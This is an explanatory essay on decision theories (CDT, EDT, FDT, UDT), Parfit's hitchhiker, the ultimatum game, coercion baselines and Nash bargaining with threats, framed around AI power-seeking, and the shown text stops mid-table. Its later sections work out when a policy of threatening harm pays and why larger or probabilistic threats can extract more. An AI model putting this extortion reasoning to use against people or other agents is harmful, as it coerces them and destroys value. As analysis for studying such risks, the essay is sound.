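# Decision theories that commit an agent to harming others unless a threshold is met, and what they imply about AI power-seeking

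## Choosing acts, choosing policies, and binding oneself in advance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given its goals and uncertain beliefs. Researchers agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about situations in which someone else can predict what the agent will do. Older theories have the agent choose one act at a time, while some newer ones have it choose a policy in advance, which is a rule covering every situation it might meet. An agent that chooses policies can favour a rule such as "harm the other party unless it concedes at least this much". No established decision theory consists of that rule, and the policy-choosing theories recommend it only if the agent has certain beliefs about whom it will meet.

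Prediction of this kind is fairly rare between humans, but it may be common between machines because other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*).

### What each theory evaluates

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The size of the gaps matters as well as the order, so a step from 0 to 100 counts for as much as a step from 100 to 200. Expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes of an act, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives the simplest case: a bet with an even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. In general, for an act $a$ with possible outcomes $o_1, o_2, \dots$,

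$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\cdot U(o_j).$$

(Dollars stand in for utility in everything below. Nothing in the formula requires an agent to care about money, or only about itself.)

The theories at issue all maximise a sum of this form, but they interpret the "if" differently. The probability of an outcome must depend on the act somehow, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. But an act can be linked to an outcome either by causing it or merely by being a sign of it, and in 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that separates the two.

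In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect, given that she performs it. Taking one box is evidence that the money is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has an expected value of only 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one box.

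Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent evaluates an act only by its effects. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now can change the probability $p$ that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000$p$ and taking both is worth 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000, so the agent takes both whatever $p$ is. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only 1,000.

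Another case, however, counts against EDT. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A CDT agent smokes, but a simple EDT agent gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing for her health.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory meant to get both cases right. An agent who follows **functional decision theory (FDT)** evaluates the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is running. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor's prediction matches the agent's choice in the same way, because it comes from a model of her procedure. So when she imagines her procedure producing "take both boxes", she imagines the predictor's model producing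 it too and the box being empty, and she therefore takes only one box. In the lesion case she smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning. Now suppose she plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin. Each gets 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, and a defector does better still against a cooperator. The FDT agent cooperates because her twin's procedure will produce the same choice as hers, whereas a CDT agent and his twin both defect.

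FDT's weak point is that it requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving a different output. A fixed procedure has only one output for a given input, so the agent must reason about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a general method for doing that. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues are more severe, arguing that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes these logical counterfactuals as the theory's "most problematic element" and tries to recover some of FDT's behaviour without them. CDT also still has defenders. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through a series of problems leading up to Newcomb's and sides with CDT in all of them.

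**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post by Wei Dai. In one of its examples, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, should the agent pay?

An agent who has updated on seeing heads finds no reason to pay, because it could have received the 10,000 only if the coin had landed tails. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on heads had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 if the predictor is accurate, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. UDT keeps to the earlier calculation. In its developed form, the agent compares policies, which are mappings from every possible observation to an act, using the beliefs it had before observing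 anything (its prior). It then does what the best policy prescribes for its actual observation. The theory is "updateless" because observations don't change the probabilities the agent uses to rank policies, though they can still affect which act it chooses.

FDT and UDT are what Yudkowsky calls **logical decision theories (LDT)**, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that others may be able to predict. The published equation for FDT ranks single outputs, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks policies, which differs little from UDT.

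MacDermott and colleagues show that decision theories differ both in the kind of dependence the agent counts (evidential, causal or logical) and, separately, in whether the agent ranks acts after updating or policies before updating. They test the combinations on Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, and a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In that version, the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the 1,000 even after seeing the million.

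| Theory | What the agent ranks | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | effects of an act | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | an act as news | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | effects of a policy, judged from the prior | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT (with UDT) | output of a procedure, judged from the prior | one box | one box | cooperate |

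In the third row, the agent leaves 1,000 dollars behind while looking at a full box. This requires only updatelessness, so it doesn't depend on the contested logical counterfactuals. However, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that the causal version fails when the other party works from an old copy of the agent's code, because nothing the agent does now can affect that copy.

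### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure as the transparent boxes but may look less contrived, because everyone in it acts for ordinary reasons. An agent is dying in the desert. A selfish driver offers a lift into town for 1,000 dollars, which the agent can only get from a cash machone once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell from the agent's face, with 99% accuracy, whether the agent will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares set the loss from being left behind at 1,000,000.

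Take an agent who will pay on arrival. With probability 0.99 the driver reads him correctly and he ends up 1,000 down. With probability 0.01 she misreads him and drives off. His expected utility is

$$-(0.99 \times 1{,}000) - (0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990.$$

An agent who will not pay gets a free ride 1% of the time and dies the other 99%, so its expected utility is −990,000. An agent who will pay has an expected utility 979,010 higher.

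Once the agent is in town, alive and standing next to the cash machine, paying would cost him 1,000. A CDT agent refuses because the ride has already happened and paying has no good effects. An EDT agent also refuses, because he can already see that he is in town and paying would give him no new evidence about that. Both can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly say "I will pay", and the driver leaves them there.

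They need a precommitment, a way of binding themselves now to an act they would not choose when the time comes. If a lawyer offered an enforceable contract, a CDT agent would sign it, and on these numbers would pay up to 979,010 dollars to do so. In town he would regret the contract, but he would still have been right to sign, because its whole benefit comes in the desert, when the driver looks at him, and its cost comes only later. Soares and Fallenstein describe the general pattern, in which an agent following CDT will pay for the chance to precommit but, without that chance, doesn't act as it would have precommitted to act.

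An updateless agent doesn't need the lawyer. She uses her prior to compare the policy "in town, pay" with the policy "in town, refuse", and gets −10,990 for paying and −990,000 for refusing. When she reaches town, she pays, because she doesn't redo the comparison with the ride taken as given. The driver could see in the desert that she would pay, so her way of choosing replaces the contract.

This is a calculation, however, and it can come out the other way. If the driver's accuracy is $r$, paying beats refusing only when

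$$-1{,}000r - 1{,}000{,}000(1-r) > -1{,}000{,}000r,$$

which holds for $r$ above roughly 0.5003. So a driver only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. With a driver who merely guesses, the updateless agent keeps her 1,000 dollars like everybody else. Honesty as such plays no part in it. She keeps a promise because, on her prior beliefs, somebody was likely to foresee whether she would.

Causal decision theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate the profitable disposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of the parallel case in Newcomb's problem, but that the act itself is still irrational once the circumstances are fixed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the standard view that taking both transparent boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with 1,000 dollars and those who irrationally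 take only one leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that a theory that advises its followers to abandon it before the next such problem is a poor candidate for the correct one. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that recommendations like theirs are easier to accept as cooperation with one's past self, which is separate from decision theory proper.

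Much of this is a dispute about what should be called "rational", and the payoffs are the same on either view. Everyone agrees that payers tend to get out of the desert, and that a CDT agent with enough warning and some means of altering itself would turn itself into a payer.

### The ultimatum game

The driver and the hitchhiker have a fixed price. When the price is negotiable, an agent's disposition can affect both whether the two sides reach a deal and how much each gets.

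In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up 10 dollars and two people play once. The proposer offers a split, here in whole dollars. The responder either accepts, and both get their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, compares this to a small town with one used car for sale, worth 5,000 dollars to its owner and 8,000 to the only interested buyer. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off and creates 3,000 dollars of value for them to divide. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than 5,300 is in effect offering the seller 1 dollar out of 10.

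The causal solution works backwards from the end. A responder who has an offer of 1 dollar in front of her can have 1 dollar or nothing, so she accepts, and the same goes for every higher offer. The proposer foresees this. Since she will accept anything from 1 upwards, he offers 1 and keeps 9. EDT gives the same result, because by the time she sees the offer, refusing it can't be good news about what the offer will be. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents this as the standard position in economics. (People in experiments behave quite differently.)

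Suppose instead that the responder refuses anything below 4 dollars, and that the proposer knows it. Offers of 1, 2 and 3 now earn him nothing, while an offer of 4 leaves him with 6, so he offers 4. She gains 3 dollars over the causal responder without having to refuse anything. As in the desert, the gain depends on the other person foreseeing what she would do. If the proposer doesn't foresee her refusal and offers 1, she earns nothing and loses the dollar she could have accepted. So if proposers who foresee the refusal offer 4 and the rest offer 1, her policy earns more on average than accepting everything only when more than one in four proposers foresee it.

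For this to work, the proposer only needs to know something of the responder's track record. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, built an evolutionary model in which fair offers emerge if proposers can learn something about which deals a responder accepted before. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, likewise find that reputation can bring about fairness in populations that adapt by learning or imitation, but that punishment and reward without reputation do not.

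The responder who turns down 1 dollar and the hitchhiker who pays in town both lose money by following through on a plan that was worth making only because someone could foresee that they would. But the driver gains 1,000 dollars when the hitchhiker pays, while the proposer loses 9 when the responder refuses. This difference doesn't enter the updateless calculation unless the agent cares about the other party's welfare. The agent compares what it would lose by following through with what others will do if they expect it to. An agent disposed to keep its promise in town might therefore also carry out a threat, and a responder who can hold out for 4 dollars could, it seems, hold out for 9.

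## What it means to threaten harm unless a threshold is met

An agent with a threshold policy follows the rule "harm the other party, or destroy what it would gain, unless it concedes at least $t$". The agent is the threatener, the other party is the target, and $t$ is the smallest concession that prevents the harm. "What it would gain" means gains the target could make without the threatener's help, such as a crop it is about to harvest. If a gain depends on the threatener's cooperation, withholding that cooperation is only a refusal, like that of a responder who holds out for 9 dollars and declines any deal that offers less.

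The threshold can be a share of a resource, as when one state demands 60% of a river's water. It can also be a single act, such as releasing a prisoner, or a standard of conduct the target must keep meeting, such as never undercutting the threatener's prices. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an essay on how agents might protect themselves against extortion, gives the basic form of such a threat as "Unless you do X (e.g. give me money), I'll kill you".

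The form of a threshold affects how firmly a threatener can hold to it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) doubts that a union could convince anyone it was immovable at an hourly wage of 2.07 dollars and a fraction, when a few cents less would do nearly as well. A round number or a principle such as profit sharing is easier to defend. But the target can dispute what a principle means. If the target can show that "productivity" or "proportionate contributions" has several meanings, onlookers can no longer tell whether it has met the threshold, and the commitment becomes much weaker.

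### Refusal, deterrence, extortion and spite

Schelling distinguishes two kinds of statement that people call threats. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if his competitor does may only be describing what he would want to do anyway, which is closer to a warning. Schelling is more interested in threats to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener gains if the target believes him and gives way, but only loses by carrying out the threat. If $h$ is the harm to the target and $c$ is the threatener's loss from inflicting it, then $c > 0$ for threats of this kind.

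Refusing a deal is also different from threatening harm. The owner of the used car, who values it at 5,000 dollars, would refuse 4,500 because he would lose by selling. He might also refuse 7,000 in the hope of getting 7,900, which costs him 2,000 if the buyer walks away. Either refusal leaves the buyer where she started. The owner has a threshold policy only if he also threatens to slash her bicycle tyres unless she pays 7,900.

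Commitment alone doesn't turn a refusal into a threat of harm, though the tactics look alike. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000 for it. Any higher price would cost him over 21,000 in all, so he would refuse it, and a seller who knows this can only take 16,000 or keep the house. The bet puts heavy pressure on the seller but leaves her no worse off than if the buyer had never turned up.

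In deterrence, the target meets the threshold by not acting, as when a government threatens war if its neighbour invades. An extortionist demands something the target would otherwise keep. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, with $t$ standing for what the threatener avoids losing in deterrence and for what he gets in extortion. But it matters who has to make the next move. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a collection of extracts from his book, includes his observation that a driver who parks across a road leaves the decision to collide to the other driver. Someone who finds the road blocked and threatens to ram the car unless it moves lacks this advantage because he must do the ramming himself.

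An extortionist also needs a way to raise the demand. Schelling imagines two countries negotiating their tariffs on cheese and cars, where one wants to threaten a purely punitive change in some other tariff. If the other side's representatives only have authority to discuss cheese and cars, the country has to wait for another occasion to make its threat.

Retaliation is a response to something the target has already done. A country that bombs its neighbour after the neighbour attacks it was following a threshold policy only if it had adopted the policy before the attack, so that the neighbour could have avoided the bombing by not attacking. Motives are often mixed, and a country may strike back mainly to make others believe its future threats.

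A spiteful agent wants the harm for its own sake, so $c$ is negative for him. This makes his threats easy to believe, and Schelling notes that a threatener may pretend to be so vengeful that his own losses don't matter to him, an option "most readily available to the truly revengeful". But spite can also make conceding pointless. If a threatener demands 6 but would get 7 worth of satisfaction from hurting the target, he would rather hurt it than be paid, and may well do so after taking the money. An ordinary threatener would rather be paid, and has no reason to do the harm once he has been.

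### Harm done because the target minds it

One proposal is to define a threat by the agent's reasons. On this view, harm is deliberate when the agent does it because the target disvalues it. The test is whether the agent would still do the same thing if the target didn't mind and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose an agent builds an interstellar road through an inhabited planet because that is the fastest route. The inhabitants lose everything, but the agent would have built the road in the same place if they had been indifferent, so on this test the harm isn't deliberate. The harm would be deliberate if the agent built through the planet only because its inhabitants couldn't bear the idea, and would have gone around it if they had been indifferent. The test gets something right about threats, since a threatener has no use for a harm that the target wouldn't mind.

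As a definition of a threat, however, the test is too broad. The ultimatum responder who refuses 1 dollar out of 10 does so because the proposer cares about money. If he didn't, her refusal would put no pressure on him and she might as well take the dollar. The test therefore puts her in the same class as an extortionist. It doesn't count the car owner's refusal of 4,500 as a threat, because he would turn it down whatever the buyer felt. The test usefully separates people who refuse for their own sake from those who refuse to put pressure on somebody, but it wrongly counts much ordinary hard bargaining as a threat.

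It can also miss cases that look like threats to the target. Suppose the road builder really does want the fastest route and offers to go around the inhabitants' planet for a fee. If the detour costs it 3 and they pay 5, it has sold them something at a profit, but they still had to pay or lose their planet, which is the same choice an extortionist would have given them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a similar case, in which Jones dislikes Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee. The philosopher Michael Gorr accepts that his own account makes this coercive, which seems too strong. Whether Smith is threatening Jones or trading with him depends on what Jones was entitled to, or could expect, before Smith's proposal.

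### Worse off than what?

That prior situation is the baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a conditional threat and a conditional offer have the same logical form. In both, the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the other person acts in a certain way. "Your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling the only cure for a disease. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. The robber is making a threat because his victim will get hurt if she keeps her purse, and people who keep their purses don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is only making an offer because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, and people don't normally get free holidays.

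Comparing a proposal with a baseline separates threats from offers as long as everyone agrees about what is normal. Nozick, in a 1969 article on coercion, described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. He illustrated the difficulty with a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that the owner is making an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if it is what ought to happen, because he has no right to inflict the beating.

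When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat. Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case. But most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and on that baseline an employer who says he will fire shirkers is threatening them just as a robber would. Alan Wertheimer's account, the most influential of those that use a moral baseline, compares the proposal with how the recipient ought to be treated, which often depends on the recipient's rights. On his account, a threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice except to give in.

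A moral baseline handles the robber and the slave owner well, but it does less well with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", since the officer may be acting properly and still seems to be coercing someone. Kiener reports that defenders of morally neutral accounts use this case against accounts like Wertheimer's. Harry Frankfurt had a different objection to Nozick's baseline, which the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the proposer's own contribution. Without the merchant, the customers would have their money and no goods, and his higher price doesn't leave them worse off than that.

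None of these baselines seems to work everywhere. The moral ones have a particular weakness in bargaining because they require the parties to know who is entitled to what, which is often what they are bargaining over. If two agents both claim an unowned asteroid, each can call its own demand a defence of its share and the other's extortion. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that an agent which treats threats differently from mutually beneficial trade has to tell them apart, and that this is quite difficult.

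To decide whether a threshold policy benefits it, the threatener only has to compare its prospects under the policy with its prospects if it leaves the target alone. So in the calculations that follow, the baseline is what each party has if the threatener does nothing, regardless of what each deserves.

### When the policy pays

Suppose the target holds 10 and the threatener holds nothing. The threatener demands $t = 6$. It can inflict a harm of $h = 8$ on the target, but loses $c = 1$ itself by doing so. The target keeps 4 if it hands over the 6, and 2 if it refuses and suffers the harm. If it is certain that the harm will follow a refusal, it does better by complying, and it would concede anything up to 8. If it thinks the harm will follow with probability $p$, it loses $8p$ on average by refusing, so the demand succeeds only if $p$ is at least 75%.

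Let $q$ be the probability that the target concedes. The threatener gets $t$ if it does and loses $c$ if it doesn't, so its policy beats leaving the target alone when

$$q\,t - (1-q)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{c}{t+c}.$$

Here that is 1/7, or about 14%. If half of all targets concede, the threatener makes 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 per target. Against a target that never concedes, it just loses 1. (This assumes that the threatener does inflict the harm after a refusal. Whether that would be rational is a separate matter.)

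Different demands give different break-even points:

| Demand $t$ | Share of targets that must concede | How likely the target must think the harm is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | 14% | 75% |
| 8 | 11% | 100% |

A greedier threatener can afford more failures because each success is worth more, but it needs targets that are surer of the harm. So the largest demand isn't always the best one. Suppose half the targets are certain that the harm will follow and the other half put it at 50%. If the threatener demands 4, everyone pays and it gets 4 each time. If it demands 8, only the first half pay and it averages 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. (Targets that are exactly indifferent pay, in both cases.)

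The break-even formula does not contain $h$, the size of the harm. The size matters to the threatener only because a larger harm makes targets more willing to pay, though everyone else may care about it much more. When a target refuses, it is left with 2 and the threatener with −1, so 9 of the original 10 are lost. At the break-even point, six targets in seven refuse, so the average encounter destroys about 7.7, while the threatener neither gains nor loses on average.

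The formula also omits the cost of commitment. Schelling's threateners have to stake their reputations, sign contracts with third parties, or delegate to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. If this costs $k$ whether or not the target concedes, the threshold for $q$ rises to $(c+k)/(t+c)$. With $k = 1$, the demand for 6 needs about 29% of targets to concede, twice as many as before.

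### Why the most damaging threat can be the most useful

If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Schelling concludes that a threat is too large to work as a deterrent only if its size makes it hard to believe. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) models two parties who choose their threats with this in mind.

Nash had already published a solution to the simpler problem in which the outcome of a failed negotiation is fixed. That outcome is the disagreement point. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list the four conditions he imposed on a reasonable bargain:

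- Rescaling either party's utilities makes no difference.
- No alternative would improve things for one party without hurting the other.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.
- If the parties' positions are symmetric, so is the bargain.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When they divide a fixed sum and value each unit equally, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left.

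In the 1953 model, the disagreement point is no longer fixed but depends on the players' threats. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model as a game in which each player first chooses a threat and then, knowing both threats, demands an amount of utility. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

Each outcome is written as a pair of payoffs, with the target's first. Without a threat, the disagreement point in the example is (10, 0). The target already has everything, so there is nothing to gain by agreeing, and the bargain is also (10, 0). Once the threatener commits to the harm if talks fail, the disagreement point moves to (2, −1). These payoffs add up to 1, so an agreement would raise the total by 9, which the two parties split equally. The target ends up with 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 and the threatener with −1 +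 4.5 = 3.5.

In general the threatener gains $(h-c)/2$, so it should choose the threat with the largest gap between the harm to the target, $h$, and the loss it would suffer itself if it carried out the threat, $c$. A threat to do 4 of harm at no loss to itself would gain it 2. A threat to do all 10 at a loss of 2 would gain it 4, so it prefers the second threat. It never suffers that loss, because in this model the two sides always settle.

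In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the economist John Harsanyi states a corollary of Nash's theory: a threat strengthens the threatener's position only if carrying it out would raise the opponent's costs of conflict by a higher proportion than the threatener's own. In the example, where the parties can transfer utility one for one, $h$ must therefore exceed $c$, so a threat to do 8 of harm at a cost of 8 gains the threatener nothing.

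The target can use the same logic. Suppose it can do 5 of harm to the threatener at a cost of 1 and commits to doing so if talks fail. The disagreement point becomes (1, −6) and the bargain becomes (8.5, 1.5), so it has recovered 2 of the 3.5 it was going to lose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the general definition: the parties' threats are in equilibrium when neither could get a better bargain by switching to another. Nash proved that in his two-player game such a point exists and is unique. (Other bargaining solutions set out to deny threateners this advantage.)

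The threatener gets only 3.5 here, although a target certain of the harm would have conceded up to 8, because in Nash's version the threatener has bound itself only to the harm. It still has to negotiate how much the target concedes, and the target can hold out too, knowing that both would lose something if the negotiation broke down. The threatener's share is therefore reduced by $c$, its loss from inflicting the harm, even though it never incurs that loss. In the take-it-or-leave-it version, the threatener has also bound itself to the demand, so the target can only accept or refuse, and the threatener's own loss doesn't affect that choice. Schelling points out that a driver can get his way by threatening to smash an old car with a new one, even though he would lose more, provided the other driver believes him.

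The even split also depends on how Nash chose among equilibria. Once the threats are fixed at (2, −1), demands of 6.5 and 3.5 are an equilibrium, but so are demands of 2 and 8, because a target facing a threatener who won't demand less than 8 can't do better than 2. Nash got a single answer by smoothing the sharp boundary between compatible and incompatible demands, then studying what happened as the smoothing shrank to zero. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) formalises another suggestion that Nash made about this choice but didn't pursue, and argues that it gives his solution a firmer foundation. So the threatener can expect 3.5 if neither side has a special ability to hold to its demand, and closer to 8 if the threatener has that ability.

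Outside the model, some threats fail, so the most damaging threat is not obviously the best. A threatener that expects some failures should prefer the smallest harm that still works. If it can only do a large harm, it can reduce the expected harm by leaving the outcome partly to chance. A commitment to inflict the harm of 8 with probability 75% is still just enough to get 6 from a target that fully believes it, and it lowers the threatener's expected loss from a refusal from 1 to 0.75. The policy then breaks even if one target in nine concedes, compared with one in seven when the harm is certain to follow a refusal.

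All of this assumes that the threatener can bind itself to carry out its threat. Harsanyi notes that Nash defined cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties bargain over an unlimited number of rounds and can sign contracts. In a single encounter, a causal agent gains nothing by incurring $c$ once the target has refused, and a target that knows this has no reason to concede unless the threatener has already bound itself.

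## How updateless reasoning can arrive at a threat

An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself, because observing a refusal doesn't change its policy. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to the ultimatum game and concludes that an updateless responder facing a proposer who uses causal decision theory holds out for 9 of the 10 dollars and gets them.

### Why the responder demands nine

Suppose each player knows exactly how the other chooses. The proposer, who follows CDT, simulates the responder receiving each offer from $1 to $9 and finds that she rejects everything below $9. Offers of $1 to $8 would earn him nothing, while an offer of $9 would earn him $1, so he offers $9. Yudkowsky remarks that a causal or evidential proposer can do nothing with such an agent "except give it almost all of your money".

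The responder chooses her policy by comparing all rules of the form "refuse anything below $m$". A proposer who foresees her rule will offer exactly $m$, as long as that leaves him something, so refusing below 9 earns her 9. Refusing below 10 doesn't work, because he would get nothing whatever he offered and would have no reason to offer 10 rather than 1. Judged before any offer is made, 9 is therefore the most she can get. If he offers 5 anyway, she refuses it. A causal responder would take the 5, and the proposer's simulation would have shown her taking it. If the proposer foresees the updateless responder's rule and offers 9, she never actually refuses anything, because all her refusals happen inside the simulation.

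Soares and Fallenstein give an algorithm for a version of UDT that searches for proofs, and it produces the same result. The agent has a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a finite list of policies. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through the policies one by one, looking for a formal proof that if its own algorithm outputs this policy, then this outcome follows. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof, and moves to the next outcome only if it finds none.

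In the ultimatum game, the responder first looks for a policy that provably yields 10, but there isn't one. It then looks for a policy that provably yields 9. Because the responder knows the proposer's procedure, it can prove that the policy "refuse any offer below 9" makes the proposer offer 9. It stops searching there, before considering an even split. When the same agent is the proposer and faces a causal responder, it again finds no proof for 10 but finds one for 9, with the policy "offer 1".

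Nobody could run this algorithm as written, because checking whether a proof exists would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein offer the algorithm only as a definition of choosing the best policy, and they warn that it has problems when the environment is partly random. If there is some chance that the proposer doesn't simulate anyone, no policy provably yields 9, and the responder has to weigh probabilities instead.

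### What the derivation assumes

The demand for 9 rests on four premises:

- The proposer can predict the responder's policy.
- He adjusts his offer to what he predicts.
- He has no such policy of his own.
- The responder's prior gives enough weight to proposers like this.

If the proposer can't predict the responder's choice, he offers her whatever he would offer a stranger, and refusing only loses her money. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an essay defending people who refuse low offers, raised a similar objection. The commenter asked whether anyone would still refuse a cent if people played through Twitter accounts that changed names after every game, so that nobody could acquire a reputation. Another commenter replied that in a world where people accept one cent, proposers will offer them one cent every time. That is true of the population, but it doesn't give any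 single responder a reason to refuse. Her refusal affects what strangers offer only if their expectations depend on how she chooses, for instance because many responders run the same software and proposers have studied it.

The prediction can be quite unreliable, though. Suppose proposers who don't foresee her refusal offer 1. Holding out for 9 then beats accepting everything if more than one in nine proposers foresee her refusal, whereas the earlier demand of 4 required more than one in four. The higher demand works with worse prediction because she risks the same dollar to win more. This changes completely if the proposers who don't foresee her refusal are generous.

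Prediction also makes no difference if the proposer doesn't act on it. Another comment on the essay describes a "5%-Bot", a proposer that always offers 5% of the money. Even an updateless responder should accept, because no policy of hers would have changed the offer. Yudkowsky similarly points out that if a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, refusing the harvest won't increase the yield.

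People seem to be sensitive to this distinction. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were far more likely to accept 2 dollars out of 10 if they knew that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. If they had simply disliked getting a small share, the rule should have made no difference. It does make sense if they refuse in order to influence proposers who could have offered more. (They might also just be angry with people who chose to be mean, which predicts the same thing.)

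It is less clear whether a capable opponent would adjust. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects to arguments that assume it would. An agent that holds out for a fixed amount deliberately keeps its policy independent of the other party's so that the other party can't exploit it. DiGiovanni asks why the agent should be confident that the other party won't reason the same way. He is responding to the claim that agents can solve bargaining by committing to fair demands, but his objection applies at least as strongly to a demand for 9.

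If the proposer has a policy of his own, the responder may have to adjust. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars as they wrote down; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that UDT is said to be a very powerful predictor. He expects it to foresee whatever he writes and choose the best reply, so he writes 9, and the agent, foreseeing this, writes 1.

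Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses, but the result follows from the same logic that gave the responder her 9 dollars. The human's choice doesn't depend on the details of the agent's policy, so the agent gains nothing by holding out. The human gets the large share because the agent takes his number as given. Being updateless therefore doesn't guarantee an agent the larger share, and if both players are updateless, neither has an obvious claim to go first.

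### How the demand depends on the prior

Now suppose the responder doesn't know what kind of proposer she will meet. A fraction $r$ of them predict her policy and adjust to it, while the rest always offer 5. This second group isn't far-fetched, since Yudkowsky reports that 85% of human proposers offer at least 4. She chooses one policy for all of them:

- "Refuse below 9" earns 9 from each proposer who adjusts and nothing from the others, for an average of $9r$.
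- "Refuse below 5" earns 5 from everyone.
- "Accept anything" earns 1 from each proposer who adjusts and 5 from the others, for an average of $r + 5(1-r)$, or $5 - 4r$.

The harsh policy beats the even one only if

$$9r > 5, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

Only a threshold of 5 or 9 can be best. Demanding less than 5 gets her less from the proposers who adjust and no more from the rest. Any demand above 5 loses everyone who offers 5, so if she goes above 5, she does best to demand 9.

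| Fraction $r$ who adjust | Refuse below 9 | Refuse below 5 | Accept anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 4.2 |
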